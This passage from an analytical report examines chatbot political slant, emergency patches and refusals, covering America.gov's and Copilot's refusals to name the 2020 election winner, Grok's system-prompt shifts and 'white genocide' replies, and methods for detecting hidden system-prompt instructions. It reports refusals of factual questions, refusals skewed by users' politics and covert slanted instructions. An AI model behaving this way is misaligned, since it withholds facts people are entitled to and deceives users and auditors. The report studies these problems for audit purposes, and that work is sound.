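| Did the silence cover both sides equally? | Unknown; reporters mostly tested Trump's claims | It covered one event for all users, but the victim was one side's candidate | No; it covered Trump but not Harris |
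| Was the question factual? | Yes, in nearly every reported refusal | Yes | No; users asked for reasons to support a candidate |
| Did the operator have a stake in the answer? | Yes, directly | Mainly its own reputation for accuracy | None that was obvious |

Only Alexa's refusals were plainly unequal. The reports on America.gov don't show whether its chatbot's refusals were also unequal, because journalists were checking the president's statements and had little reason to ask questions that would embarrass Democrats. A simple test, which no one is known to have run, would have been to ask the chatbot who won in 2020 and who won in 2024, several times each, while the refusals were occurring. If it had named Trump as the winner in 2024 but called the 2020 result political commentary, the bias would have been clear.

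A rule that applies to both sides can still help one more than the other. Suppose a chatbot is correcting 50 false claims by politician A and 10 by politician B when its operator bars it from commenting on any politician's claims. A then avoids 50 corrections, while B avoids only 10. Leaving the chatbot alone doesn't solve the problem, because most of the corrections will then fall on A, whose supporters may call the chatbot biased.

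Operators can defend refusing a question of opinion more easily than refusing a factual one. Many people would accept that a voice assistant shouldn't recommend a candidate. Describing a certified election result as "political commentary" is harder to justify, because it treats a settled fact as one opinion among several. It might also lead some users to think the result is in doubt, though showing this would take an experiment like those researchers have run on how people judge refusals.

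Operators have a good reason to refuse some factual questions, because chatbots get them wrong. On the eve of the November 2026 midterm elections, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and making mistakes about voting. Meta could cite the risk of errors because its chatbot was giving false answers about the shooting. The administration would have found this harder, because reporters had checked America.gov's original answers and found them accurate and based on official sources.

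The operator's stake in the answer matters most when outsiders can't see why a chatbot refused. In 2024, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots also declined to say who had won the 2020 election. Microsoft's Copilot replied "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" and told users to search instead, according to a Wired article quoted in Election Law Blog's *Google and Microsoft’s AI Chatbots Refuse to Say Who Won*. America.gov refused the same question similarly two years later. Unlike America.gov's operator, neither company was led by someone who claimed to have won that election, so excessive caution was a more natural explanation for their refusals. But they still withheld a fact that voters might need, and someone worried about election denial could fault all three operators equally.

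### Fixes that attracted little attention

X made a less drastic fix to Grok in August 2024. The secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, who run elections in those states, had written to Musk to complain that Grok gave false information about ballot deadlines after Biden left the presidential race. They wanted Grok to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by their national association. Fortune (2024) reported that X instead had Grok begin its responses to such questions by recommending Vote.gov.

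The change took weeks, so it barely qualifies as an emergency fix. Unlike a refusal, it still gave users a response, along with a source they could check. Everyone saw the same recommendation, and a correct ballot deadline doesn't favour either party. Musk had endorsed Trump the month before, so people had some reason to be suspicious of how X handled election questions. No protest like the one over America.gov is known to have followed. People may have approved of the change, or few may have noticed or cared.

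OpenAI used similar referrals as a planned measure for the 2024 US election. It reported that about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the election. It also reported that on election day and the day after, about 2 million more responses encouraged people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. The company also worked to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates, even when users asked it to. OpenAI's figures count responses, so they don't measure how many people received these messages or what those people thought of them.

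Cases like these rarely enter the debate because journalists write about fixes that cause controversy. Suppose developers make 200 politically sensitive fixes in a year, journalists report on 10 of them, and critics allege bias in 8 of those 10. Someone who follows the news would conclude that 80% of such fixes provoke accusations. If the other 190 drew no complaints, the true figure would be 4%. Nobody knows the real numbers, because developers don't publish a list of their fixes.

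News reports also overrepresent people with strong opinions. Schiff is a prominent opponent of Trump, and Legum and Dale were looking for false statements by the president. Their accounts are weak evidence of how Trump's supporters judged the original answers or the refusals. Some supporters may have thought the chatbot was biased on Tuesday morning and fixed by that afternoon, the opposite of what the headlines implied. Most visitors probably never asked the chatbot about an election.

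The reports on America.gov are also weak as tests. Each journalist asked only a few questions, worded differently and often at an unrecorded time, and none could see which model had replied or whether the reply had been stored. The reports do show that the refusals occurred and that critics saw a political motive in them. They don't measure trust, which may soon matter more. The site is due to start handling applications for services such as Medicare in early 2027, and people who suspect it of hiding an election result will have to decide whether to believe its information about their benefits.

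## Measurements of political answers before and after a change

A more rigorous test than the reporters' checks on America.gov would be to ask the old and new versions of a chatbot the same questions, many times each, and score all the answers by the same rule.

Detecting a change in a chatbot's political slant takes many answers from each version. Suppose a chatbot leans right on a tax question 30% of the time and left otherwise. Someone who asks once before a patch and once after it has a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) of getting answers that lean in opposite directions, even if the patch changed nothing. With 100 answers from each version, the share that lean right would usually differ by less than 13 percentage points without a real change, so a larger gap is a reason to suspect one.

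The old version of a chatbot is usually the hardest thing for an auditor to get, because developers retire models and rarely publish old system prompts. An auditor who saved no answers before the public failure may have nothing to compare with the new ones. Researchers also usually send questions through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model, and this may leave out the system prompt that ordinary users get. Their test would then miss a change to that prompt. Phan, Kim and colleagues note in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) that Anthropic, for example, adds instructions on political even-handedness to conversations on its Claude website but not to API requests.

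### The New York Times test of Grok

xAI had published many of Grok's system prompts, which allowed *The New York Times* to reconstruct the chatbot's earlier behaviour. For "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image", published in September 2025, the newspaper examined thousands of answers, according to New England Public Media. The method is described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and sent them through Grok's API together with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. This works even for days when nobody was saving answers. It works less well for instructions that xAI left out of its published prompts, such as those it later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

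By 11 July 2025, more than half of Grok's answers had moved right and about a third had moved left. The rightward shifts were mainly on government and the economy, and most of the leftward ones were on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData reproduces. "Grok shifted right" was therefore a fair summary of the count, but someone who asked mostly about abortion could have seen answers move left. An average score can hide even more, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

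The counts alone are weak evidence of a general move to the right. If "more than half" of the 41 questions means 21 and "about a third" means 14, then 21 moved right, 14 moved left and six did not move. A sign test leaves out those six and treats the other 35 as tosses of a fair coin, which would land on the same side, heads or tails, at least 21 times in about 31% of attempts. Even if all 27 questions that did not move left had moved right, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 6%, just above the 5% cutoff that researchers conventionally use.

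This doesn't mean that Grok's answers stayed the same. The sign test doesn't measure how far each answer moved or how consistently it moved over repeated runs. It tests only whether the pattern would probably hold for other political questions, and even for that it assumes that the 41 questions are an independent random sample. They are not, because NORC wrote them to measure people's ideology, and answers on related subjects tend to move together.

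The choice of questions could reverse the overall result. Suppose an update moves 80% of answers on economics to the right and 10% to the left, but moves 20% of answers on social issues to the right and 60% to the left. A survey with 20 questions of each kind would find 20 rightward shifts and 14 leftward ones. A survey with 10 economic and 30 social questions would find 14 rightward shifts and 19 leftward ones.

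The *Times* test also measured Grok's answers after what appears to be an emergency patch, xAI's deletion of the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers clearly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. In one of the newspaper's examples, Grok said on 8 July that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and by 11 July that there were two. A fix for offensive posts therefore changed answers to ordinary political questions, though some movement to the left was to be expected because the deletion undid a rightward edit.

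The reporters also tested a version of Grok without these instructions, which xAI sells to businesses. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that most of the public version's slant on these questions came from the system prompt rather than from training.

### Two releases of Grok and five kinds of user

The *Times* test measured how Grok's answers changed from one prompt to another, but a chatbot can also change how it treats different users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the September 2026 study that found a change in Grok's behaviour on abortion, measured this with scripted conversations. A simulated user reveals a political outlook over several messages, asks "So should abortion be legal?" and then presses twice for a direct answer. The study ran 50 of these conversations for each of five political identities, first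 with Grok 3 in February 2026 and again with Grok 4.3 in July.

Another model, GPT-5.5, scored Grok's answers from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). It counted answers that took no position as refusals, even if they explained both sides at length.

| User's stated politics | Grok 3 took a position | Mean score | Grok 4.3 took a position | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
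| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with users on both sides. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but gave strong liberals answers near the middle of the scale. It also took a position more often with conservatives, doing so in 24 of 150 replies to strongly conservative users, compared with two for Grok 3.

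The overall average shows almost none of this. If every refusal counts as a neutral 5, the average moves only from 5.10 to 4.72, because both releases refused at least 80% of the time. Among replies that took a position, the average falls from about 5.7 to 3.6. That drop is also hard to interpret, because Grok changed both what it said and which users it answered.

Joan Timoneda of Purdue University, who ran the study, warns that it cannot show why Grok changed. Nobody can repeat the February half, because Grok 3 is no longer available. The comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations. Those conversations were not part of the preregistered experiment and included no control group of users who revealed nothing about themselves.

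The two releases were also five months apart and differed in far more than a single patch, so the method is more useful than the result for studying emergency patches. An auditor who ran the same script every week would already have a baseline when a public failure occurred.

### Detecting a hidden instruction

Both of these studies needed a rule for deciding which answers lean left or right. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a method that needs no such rule because it looks only for evidence that the answers have changed. They adapted it from a technique for checking whether two chatbots use the same system prompt. It works as follows:

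1. Ask several open-ended questions, many times each, before and after the suspected change.
2. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar content get similar numbers.
3. Average the embeddings of the old answers to get a vector *a*, and those of the new answers to get a vector *b*. Calculate their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 if the two point in the same direction.
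4. For each question, mix the old and new answers, divide them at random into two groups and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often the random groups are as dissimilar as the real ones, or more so. If this happens less than 5% of the time, flag a change.

If nothing has changed, an answer's date doesn't matter, so grouping answers by date should give results similar to grouping them at random. Shuffling answers only within each question keeps differences between topics from affecting the result.

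Kröger and Barkett tested this method on changes they had made themselves. In one experiment, they gave models a neutral system prompt, then one that made the model a believer in a particular conspiracy theory but told it not to mention the belief. Although they asked only general political questions, the method classified 98% to 100% of the comparisons correctly.

They also took the system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4 and wrote a version biased towards a conservative Christian worldview. The method flagged all 37 comparisons where the prompts differed and none of the 13 where they were the same. But all 37 involved the same altered prompt, so the result shows only that the method reliably detects that one alteration. A better trial would have used the instruction behind Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, but xAI never released it.

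The method's main weakness is that it's too sensitive. Even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable change, so the test might flag a spelling correction as well as a new political instruction. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests a chatbot every day with a 5% threshold should expect about 18 a year, even if the developer changes nothing.

After an emergency patch, people usually know that something has changed, so the method would be most useful for checking how far the change spread. If a developer says the patch altered only answers about immigration, an auditor could run the test on abortion and taxes. If the test detected a change there, someone should read those answers, because the test would not show the direction of the change.

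### Lopsided refusals

Refusals must be measured separately. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), an early study of refusals, tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Each conversation began with a short biography of an imaginary user, followed by a request, such as one to argue for nationalising major industries. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 refused.

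| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning request | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning request | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was much more likely to refuse when a request conflicted with the user's politics. An auditor has to vary both the user and the request to find this pattern. With equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning requests from each user, GPT-3.5 refused conservatives 56% of the time and liberals 58%. With equal numbers of conservative and liberal users making the requests, it refused 60% of right-leaning requests and 54% of left-leaning ones.

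GPT-3.5 also responded to indirect clues to a user's politics, treating fans of American football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives, although the correlation was moderate (0.42). The refusal rates are higher than an ordinary user would have encountered, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not for others. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, so they may have resembled stereotypes more than real people.

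Newer models can be lopsided in other ways. In Timoneda's study, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of those conservatives got a liberal answer, so this was not clearly favourable treatment. GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of the time overall, though it refused conservatives slightly more often than liberals. Google's Gemma 4 refused in all 900 answers, but on climate change it refused sceptics about half the time and other users almost never.

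A new release can abruptly change how often a model refuses political questions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered questions from two political quizzes, whereas its successor, Sonnet 4.5, often refused even after repeated prompting. If an auditor scores only the questions each version answers, a change in refusals can look like a change in political slant.

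### Even-handedness scores

In November 2025, Anthropic published a set of paired requests from opposite political sides, along with even-handedness scores that appear in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. In May 2026, Phan and colleagues used the same pairs to test newer models.

| Developer | November 2025 | May 2026 | Refusals, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% | 3% |
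| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% | 8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% | 1% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% | 10% |

Grok's score appears to have fallen sharply, and refusals can't be the main reason. If Grok 4.3 refused 10% of requests, refusals would affect at most 20% of the pairs, and only if each refusal fell in a different pair. The rest of the shortfall must come from differences in the quality or tone of the help Grok gave.

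However, the two sets of scores may not be comparable, because AI models did the grading both times and can score the same answers differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude may give more weight than GPT-5 to whether two answers match in substance and quality. A stricter grader could explain why Claude and Gemini scored a few points lower in May, but it could explain Grok's 43-point fall only if it was far stricter with Grok than with the other two.

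A second test by Phan and colleagues gives more reason to doubt that Grok became much less even-handed. They wrote requests to praise and criticise 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and had GPT-5.5 grade every model's answers. One score measures whether the tone and framing are the same for both sides. The other is called Helpfulness Consistency but measures the average helpfulness of the answers. Grok 4 averaged 50.5% across the two scores and Grok 4.3 averaged 48.4%, a drop of only 2.1 points. Grok 4.3 scored as less even-handed than its main American rivals on both tests, but the large decline appears only in the comparison across different graders.

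The same researchers also tested something similar to a quick patch, running Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. The instructions raised the score for balanced tone from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered the score for helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed. Claude became more balanced largely by giving both sides less of what they asked for, which a developer measuring only balance would have missed.

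Retraining did better. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, which raised its score for balance from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. They designed both the training and this test, which probably helped, but the model also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's paired prompts. As a side effect, the model's choices between policies moved from near those of Democratic politicians towards the centre.

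Such gains may not last. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. Phan and colleagues also found an improvement, from 40.4% for GPT-4o to 64.7% for GPT-5 on the average of their two scores. But GPT-5.2 scored 43.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.2%, both below GPT-5. A single before-and-after comparison could therefore show a large gain, a small gain or a decline, depending on the releases chosen.

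### Why tests disagree about Grok

Recent tests give conflicting results on whether Grok leans left or right. In June 2026, *The Washington Post* put political questions to six leading models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, most of Grok's answers leaned left, as did most of those from Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets as conservative. GPT-5.5's answers leaned left the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports broadly similar results for ChatGPT and Gemini.

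A month earlier, a Forum AI study had found that Grok's biased answers tilted mainly to the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left. The researchers asked more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Phan and colleagues also placed Grok 4.3 to the right of centre when they made it choose between policies. Brookings got conflicting results for Grok, which had moved right on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, but came out as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew Research Center quiz.

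These findings can all be accurate. A model may favour conservative economic policies, explain abortion in terms that liberals prefer and choose right-leaning news sources. Its measured slant then depends on how many questions a test has on each subject and what counts as slanted. This seriously weakens comparisons between one organisation's test from before a patch and another's from afterwards. The *Times* test is more informative about change, despite having few questions, because the reporters used the same questions throughout.

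Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies to people who had asked about baseball and taxes. Even a well-designed set of political questions would have missed this, so an auditor also needs to ask some ordinary questions.

These tests all measure the model's answers, not what users notice. An auditor can compare hundreds of conversations, but a liberal who gets a refusal cannot know that a conservative got an answer. A single notorious screenshot might also convince people that a chatbot is biased even if its average score has not changed. To measure perceived slant, researchers have to ask people to rate the answers, as in the study described by Harrison (2025), *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Tests of the answers alone are an even poorer guide to what people believe about motives.

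## Experiments on perceived slant and trust in chatbots

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the politics of chatbot answers and tested whether giving the chatbots a short instruction to be neutral changed those judgements. The study is the closest known test of how people react to a prompt patch, because a developer could add such an instruction to a system prompt in an evening.

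When a company publicly fixes a chatbot, the chatbot's answers change, people hear about the change, and they may revise their view of which party the company favours. Researchers have studied each of these three effects separately.

### What the answers say

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 24 models from eight companies questions on 30 political topics, including gun control, tariffs and birthright citizenship. Respondents compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that respondents said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and in which direction. They made 180,126 judgements in total, about 18 each.

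Averaging the judgements gives each model a slant score, which is negative if people see a lean towards the Democrats. The simplest method counts a left lean as −1, a right lean as +1 and no lean as 0. If 30% of the judgements of a model are "left", 13% are "right" and the rest are "no lean", its score is 0.13 − 0.30 = −0.17, which is also the score of OpenAI's o3. The score measures the balance of opinion, so it doesn't show how many people see a slant. A model would also score −0.17 if 50% of the judgements were "left" and 33% were "right", although its users would disagree about it far more.

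Respondents saw a left lean in o3's answers on 27 topics and no lean on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with a left lean on six topics, a right lean on three and none on 21. Comparing two answers is probably easier than rating one alone, because people differ in what they call slightly biased. But an answer's rating may then depend on the answer beside it.

Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller one in the models of seven. Some of these leans must have been slight, because the overall averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

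The Democrats' ratings are more surprising because many Democrats saw a bias in favour of their own side. The hostile media effect alone would have led them to see a bias against it. Party still affected how large a slant people saw.

The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. Without the instruction, one of Alibaba's models had argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. With it, one of Google's models gave strong arguments on both sides and concluded there was no widespread consensus. Neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". People saw less bias in these answers, rated their quality higher and were more likely to trust them. The perceived left lean fell particularly among Republicans, who also reported modestly more interest in using the models in future.

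This is good evidence that a developer can reduce perceived slant without retraining a model. It is weaker evidence about emergency patches, because respondents judged only the answers, with no public failure in mind and without knowing that anyone had added an instruction. The models started with a perceived left lean, so making them neutral moved them towards Republicans. A patch that corrects a right lean, as xAI's deletion of the "politically incorrect" line was meant to do, might please Democrats instead.

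Stray and colleagues collected approval ratings that show how much such a change might lower approval on the side that preferred the old answers. Replacing GPT-5.4's default answers with balanced ones raised approval among conservatives by 0.08 and lowered it among liberals by 0.03. One step on the five-point scale equals 0.25, so approval rose by about a third of a step among conservatives and fell by about an eighth of a step among liberals.

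Participants rarely objected to balanced answers, though one wrote of an answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". People gave very low ratings to 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the default answers and 14% of the one-sided answers. On average, they rated a balanced answer almost as fair as one that argued their own view.

A hurried patch might do less well than these balanced answers. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write an argument for each side and then merge the two into four short paragraphs, and they rejected drafts that gave one side more lines. Approval also fell when the question was politically or emotionally charged. Many people deliberately ask provocative questions after a public failure, whereas Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided leading ones.

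The type of request may also explain why similar instructions made Claude Opus 4.7 less helpful in an automated test. The test used requests for praise or criticism, whereas someone who asks whether the country should keep the death penalty may be content to hear both sides.

A chatbot may also need fixing because it is too neutral. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that both were bad and that the judgement was up to each individual. Hall recounts in *AI's Political Architecture* that Google quickly corrected this. A general instruction to be neutral would make such answers more likely unless it also specified which questions have a clear answer.

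Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions whose answers depend on values, so their results don't show how people would judge a change to a factual answer, such as America.gov's answer about the 2020 election. Hall told Harrison that people might see even a plain statement of facts as biased, and planned to test this.

A company that patches a chatbot overnight might have a measured slant score by morning, but it can't easily find out how slanted people will think the patched chatbot is. Grimmer said that the models could write more neutral answers but could not assess bias as the respondents did, so an AI grader is a poor substitute for human raters. Hall considers large surveys too expensive to run regularly.

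### What people hear about the system

People may judge the same answer differently if they have just read that the chatbot is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans between December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant believed at least one of six economic claims that most academic economists reject, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed one of these claims with GPT-4.1 over three rounds.

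The model had instructions to persuade every participant to accept the economists' view, without making up evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison varied only the screen participants saw beforehand, assigning it at random. They measured belief in the claim on a scale from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation, so a larger fall means more persuasion.

| Screen before the conversation | Mean change in belief | Persuasion lost (95% confidence interval) |
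|---|---|---|
| Blank waiting screen | −1.20 | – |
| General notice that bias may remain despite efforts to produce balanced answers | Not reliably different from the blank screen | None detected |
| Warning that the training data favour the other party | −0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same warning, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | −0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

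The strongest warning reduced the average change in belief by 28%, from 1.20 points to 0.86. After that warning, 22.1% of participants dropped the claim entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 34.4% after the blank screen.

Republicans and Democrats read different versions of the strongest warning, both of which used only true facts about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party. Critics of a patch can also choose true facts to suit their audience, because a large company usually has some connection to each party.

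The personal details about Altman added little. Participants who read only about the training data changed their beliefs by 0.93 points, just 0.07 more than those who also read about Altman. Most of the effect came from the claim that the chatbot favoured the other side. A chatbot's owner probably matters more when the owner is as well known and outspoken as Musk, but this experiment can't show that.

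The warnings' effects did not differ reliably between Democrats and Republicans and were not limited to strong partisans. In the conversations, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or stopped trying. This suggests that the warnings worked by prompting people to argue with the chatbot. Because the chatbot was responding to more objections from this group, its later replies may also have differed from those it gave other groups.

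The general notice is the part of the experiment most relevant to a developer announcing a fix. It said that AI systems may still show bias despite efforts to design them for balanced responses, and advised people to treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". After the conversation, people who had read the notice believed the mistaken claim 0.026 points more strongly than those who had seen the blank screen (standard error 0.089). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.20 points, which is equivalent to anything from a 12% gain in persuasion to a 17% loss, relative to the normal change of 1.20 points.

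So the notice may have done some harm that the experiment was too small to detect, but it did significantly less harm than either partisan warning. Participants seem to have minded a bias towards the other party much more than an admission that the system was imperfect.

A company's own announcement may not be as harmless as the general notice. The notice mentioned no offensive answer or repair, so participants had no incident to be angry about and no company decision to interpret. After a real failure, people may also read the company's statement alongside posts accusing it of censorship. That would be like receiving the general notice and a partisan warning together, which DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test.

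### Whose side people think it is on

People can also react to the party they associate with a chatbot, regardless of its answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall removed this influence by hiding the models' names. In a new round of ratings covering the major models available by late summer 2025, respondents judged Grok's answers the most left-leaning. Hall reports that even Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five models.

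Weeks earlier, users who knew they were talking to Grok had accused it of leaning right. Their accusations concerned particular answers, while the blind ratings are averages across many topics, so both could be accurate. The researchers may have tested Grok without xAI's system prompt for the public version, which *The New York Times* found had caused most of that version's slant. Musk's reputation may also have affected how people read Grok's answers when they knew it was his chatbot. Nobody is known to have tested this by showing people the same Grok answers with and without the name.

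For *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose a political issue and discuss it with GPT-4.1 in September 2025. The researchers randomly presented the chatbot as a Democrat or a Republican and, separately, had it agree or disagree with the participant. They mainly tested whether breaking expectations, for example with a Republican chatbot that agreed with a Democrat, would reduce hostility between the parties. It did immediately after the conversation, but most of the effects had faded a month later.

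Trust in AI also fell in those conversations. The table compares trust in each group with trust among people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot's party | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own party | Baseline | −0.495 points |
| The other party | −0.447 points | −0.255 points |

These results are exploratory because Kim and colleagues had not listed trust in advance as an outcome to test. The pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

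Disagreement lowered trust by 0.495 points when the chatbot had the participant's party label, but raised it by 0.192 points when it had the other party's. Participants trusted a chatbot that disagreed with them and had the other party's label 0.255 points less than one that agreed and had their own party's label. If disagreement and the other party's label each reduced trust independently, that loss would have been more than 0.9 points, and the disagreeing chatbot from the other party would have been trusted least. People apparently trusted a chatbot more when its opinion matched its party label, even if they disliked the opinion.

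An opponent who agreed lowered people's satisfaction with the conversation by only 0.28 points, while one who disagreed lowered it by 0.71, even though people trusted the second more. A developer that judges a patch by users' satisfaction could therefore miss a loss of trust.

Participants may have lost trust in the chatbots with unexpected opinions because the chatbots seemed broken, because their politics seemed suspicious, or both. Participants thought that these chatbots represented their assigned party less accurately. The manipulation was also imperfect, because only 54% of the people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them said afterwards that it had mostly disagreed.

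If the pattern is real, a company with a partisan reputation could lose trust among both conservatives and liberals by moving its chatbot towards the centre. Suppose most users think of the chatbot as conservative, and a patch makes its answers more liberal. Conservatives would then find that a perceived ally disagreed with them, and liberals would find that a perceived opponent agreed with them. Both combinations reduced trust in this experiment. Applying the result to real chatbots is speculative, since they seldom declare a party and people form their view of them over months instead of a few exchanges.

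Disagreement can also lower trust when there are no party labels. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss a social issue with a chatbot that supported their view, opposed it or stayed balanced. People tended to trust the chatbot less if it always opposed them. When a patched chatbot stops agreeing with someone, that person may trust it less even if they never think about the company's politics.

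### From perceived slant to trust

People can think a chatbot is biased and still trust chatbots about as much as before. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, the strongest warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.17). At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw a blank screen would be more trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw the warning about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

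The same warning had larger effects on opinions about the conversation itself. It lowered ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and willingness to use AI again to challenge one's views by 0.20. Participants could discount what one chatbot told them about rent control without thinking much differently about chatbots in general. The small change in general trust may therefore understate how much the warning hurt opinions of the chatbot it concerned, and an emergency patch usually concerns a single product.

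The hidden-persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. Stray and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who approved of an answer also tended to trust the AI that wrote it and to say they would use it again. But participants answered all these questions about the same text on the same screen, so annoyance with the text could have lowered all their ratings, and the correlation doesn't show that perceived slant caused the distrust. On average, people were also less willing to say they could trust the AI than to approve of its answer.

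Many people distrust chatbots for reasons that have little to do with party politics. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, gave 331 people in Germany a chatbot to help them prepare for the 2024 European Parliament election. It explained the parties' positions and ranked the parties by how well they matched the user's views. Many participants did not trust it because such chatbots get facts wrong and because this one did not disclose its sources or training. Most would still use a similar chatbot again.

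A patch that only made this chatbot more even-handed would not have addressed those complaints. However, the participants leaned left, averaging 3.8 on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). The study is therefore a poor guide to right-wing users, who in the American ratings saw the largest left lean.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment has measured perceived slant and trust after showing people a chatbot's answers from before and after an emergency fix, or after telling them that a developer had made one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall changed the answers without telling participants. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people about bias but did not change the model's instructions. Kim and colleagues assigned the chatbot a political party, which stayed the same throughout the conversation.

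No known experiment has tested the effect of a fix's speed either. The same correction might look more political if it appeared overnight, after an angry post by a senator or the company's owner, than if it arrived a month later in a routine update. People might also see a quick fix as a sign that the company took the problem seriously. The existing experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities because participants had no information about when or why the model had changed.

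Researchers could test much of this with saved answers from a real incident. They would randomly assign participants to see either the old or the new answers, and to receive no explanation, a plain notice of the fix, or the same notice with a report that the owner had complained beforehand. Comparing the old and new answers among people given no explanation would isolate the effect of the new wording. Among people who saw the new answers, comparing those given no explanation with those given the plain notice would show the effect of knowing about the fix. Comparing the two notices would show the effect of a suspected motive. The survey should ask about trust in that chatbot as well as in AI generally.

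Such an experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of 0.10 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold. The six groups in this design would require about 9,400 people, though fewer would be enough if the researchers also measured each person's trust beforehand. The participants would still be reading about an incident that was already over. To capture the reaction to a live patch, researchers would need to be surveying the same people regularly before the failure happened.

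## Experiments on refusals, explanations and apologies

A developer that blocks a topic overnight has to decide how the chatbot will decline questions about it and what the company will tell the public. Researchers have run experiments on both. Few of these experiments used political questions, and most tested a single reply, removal or apology instead of a change to a deployed system. But they show how far wording can soften the reaction to an unwelcome decision.

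### Five ways to handle a risky request

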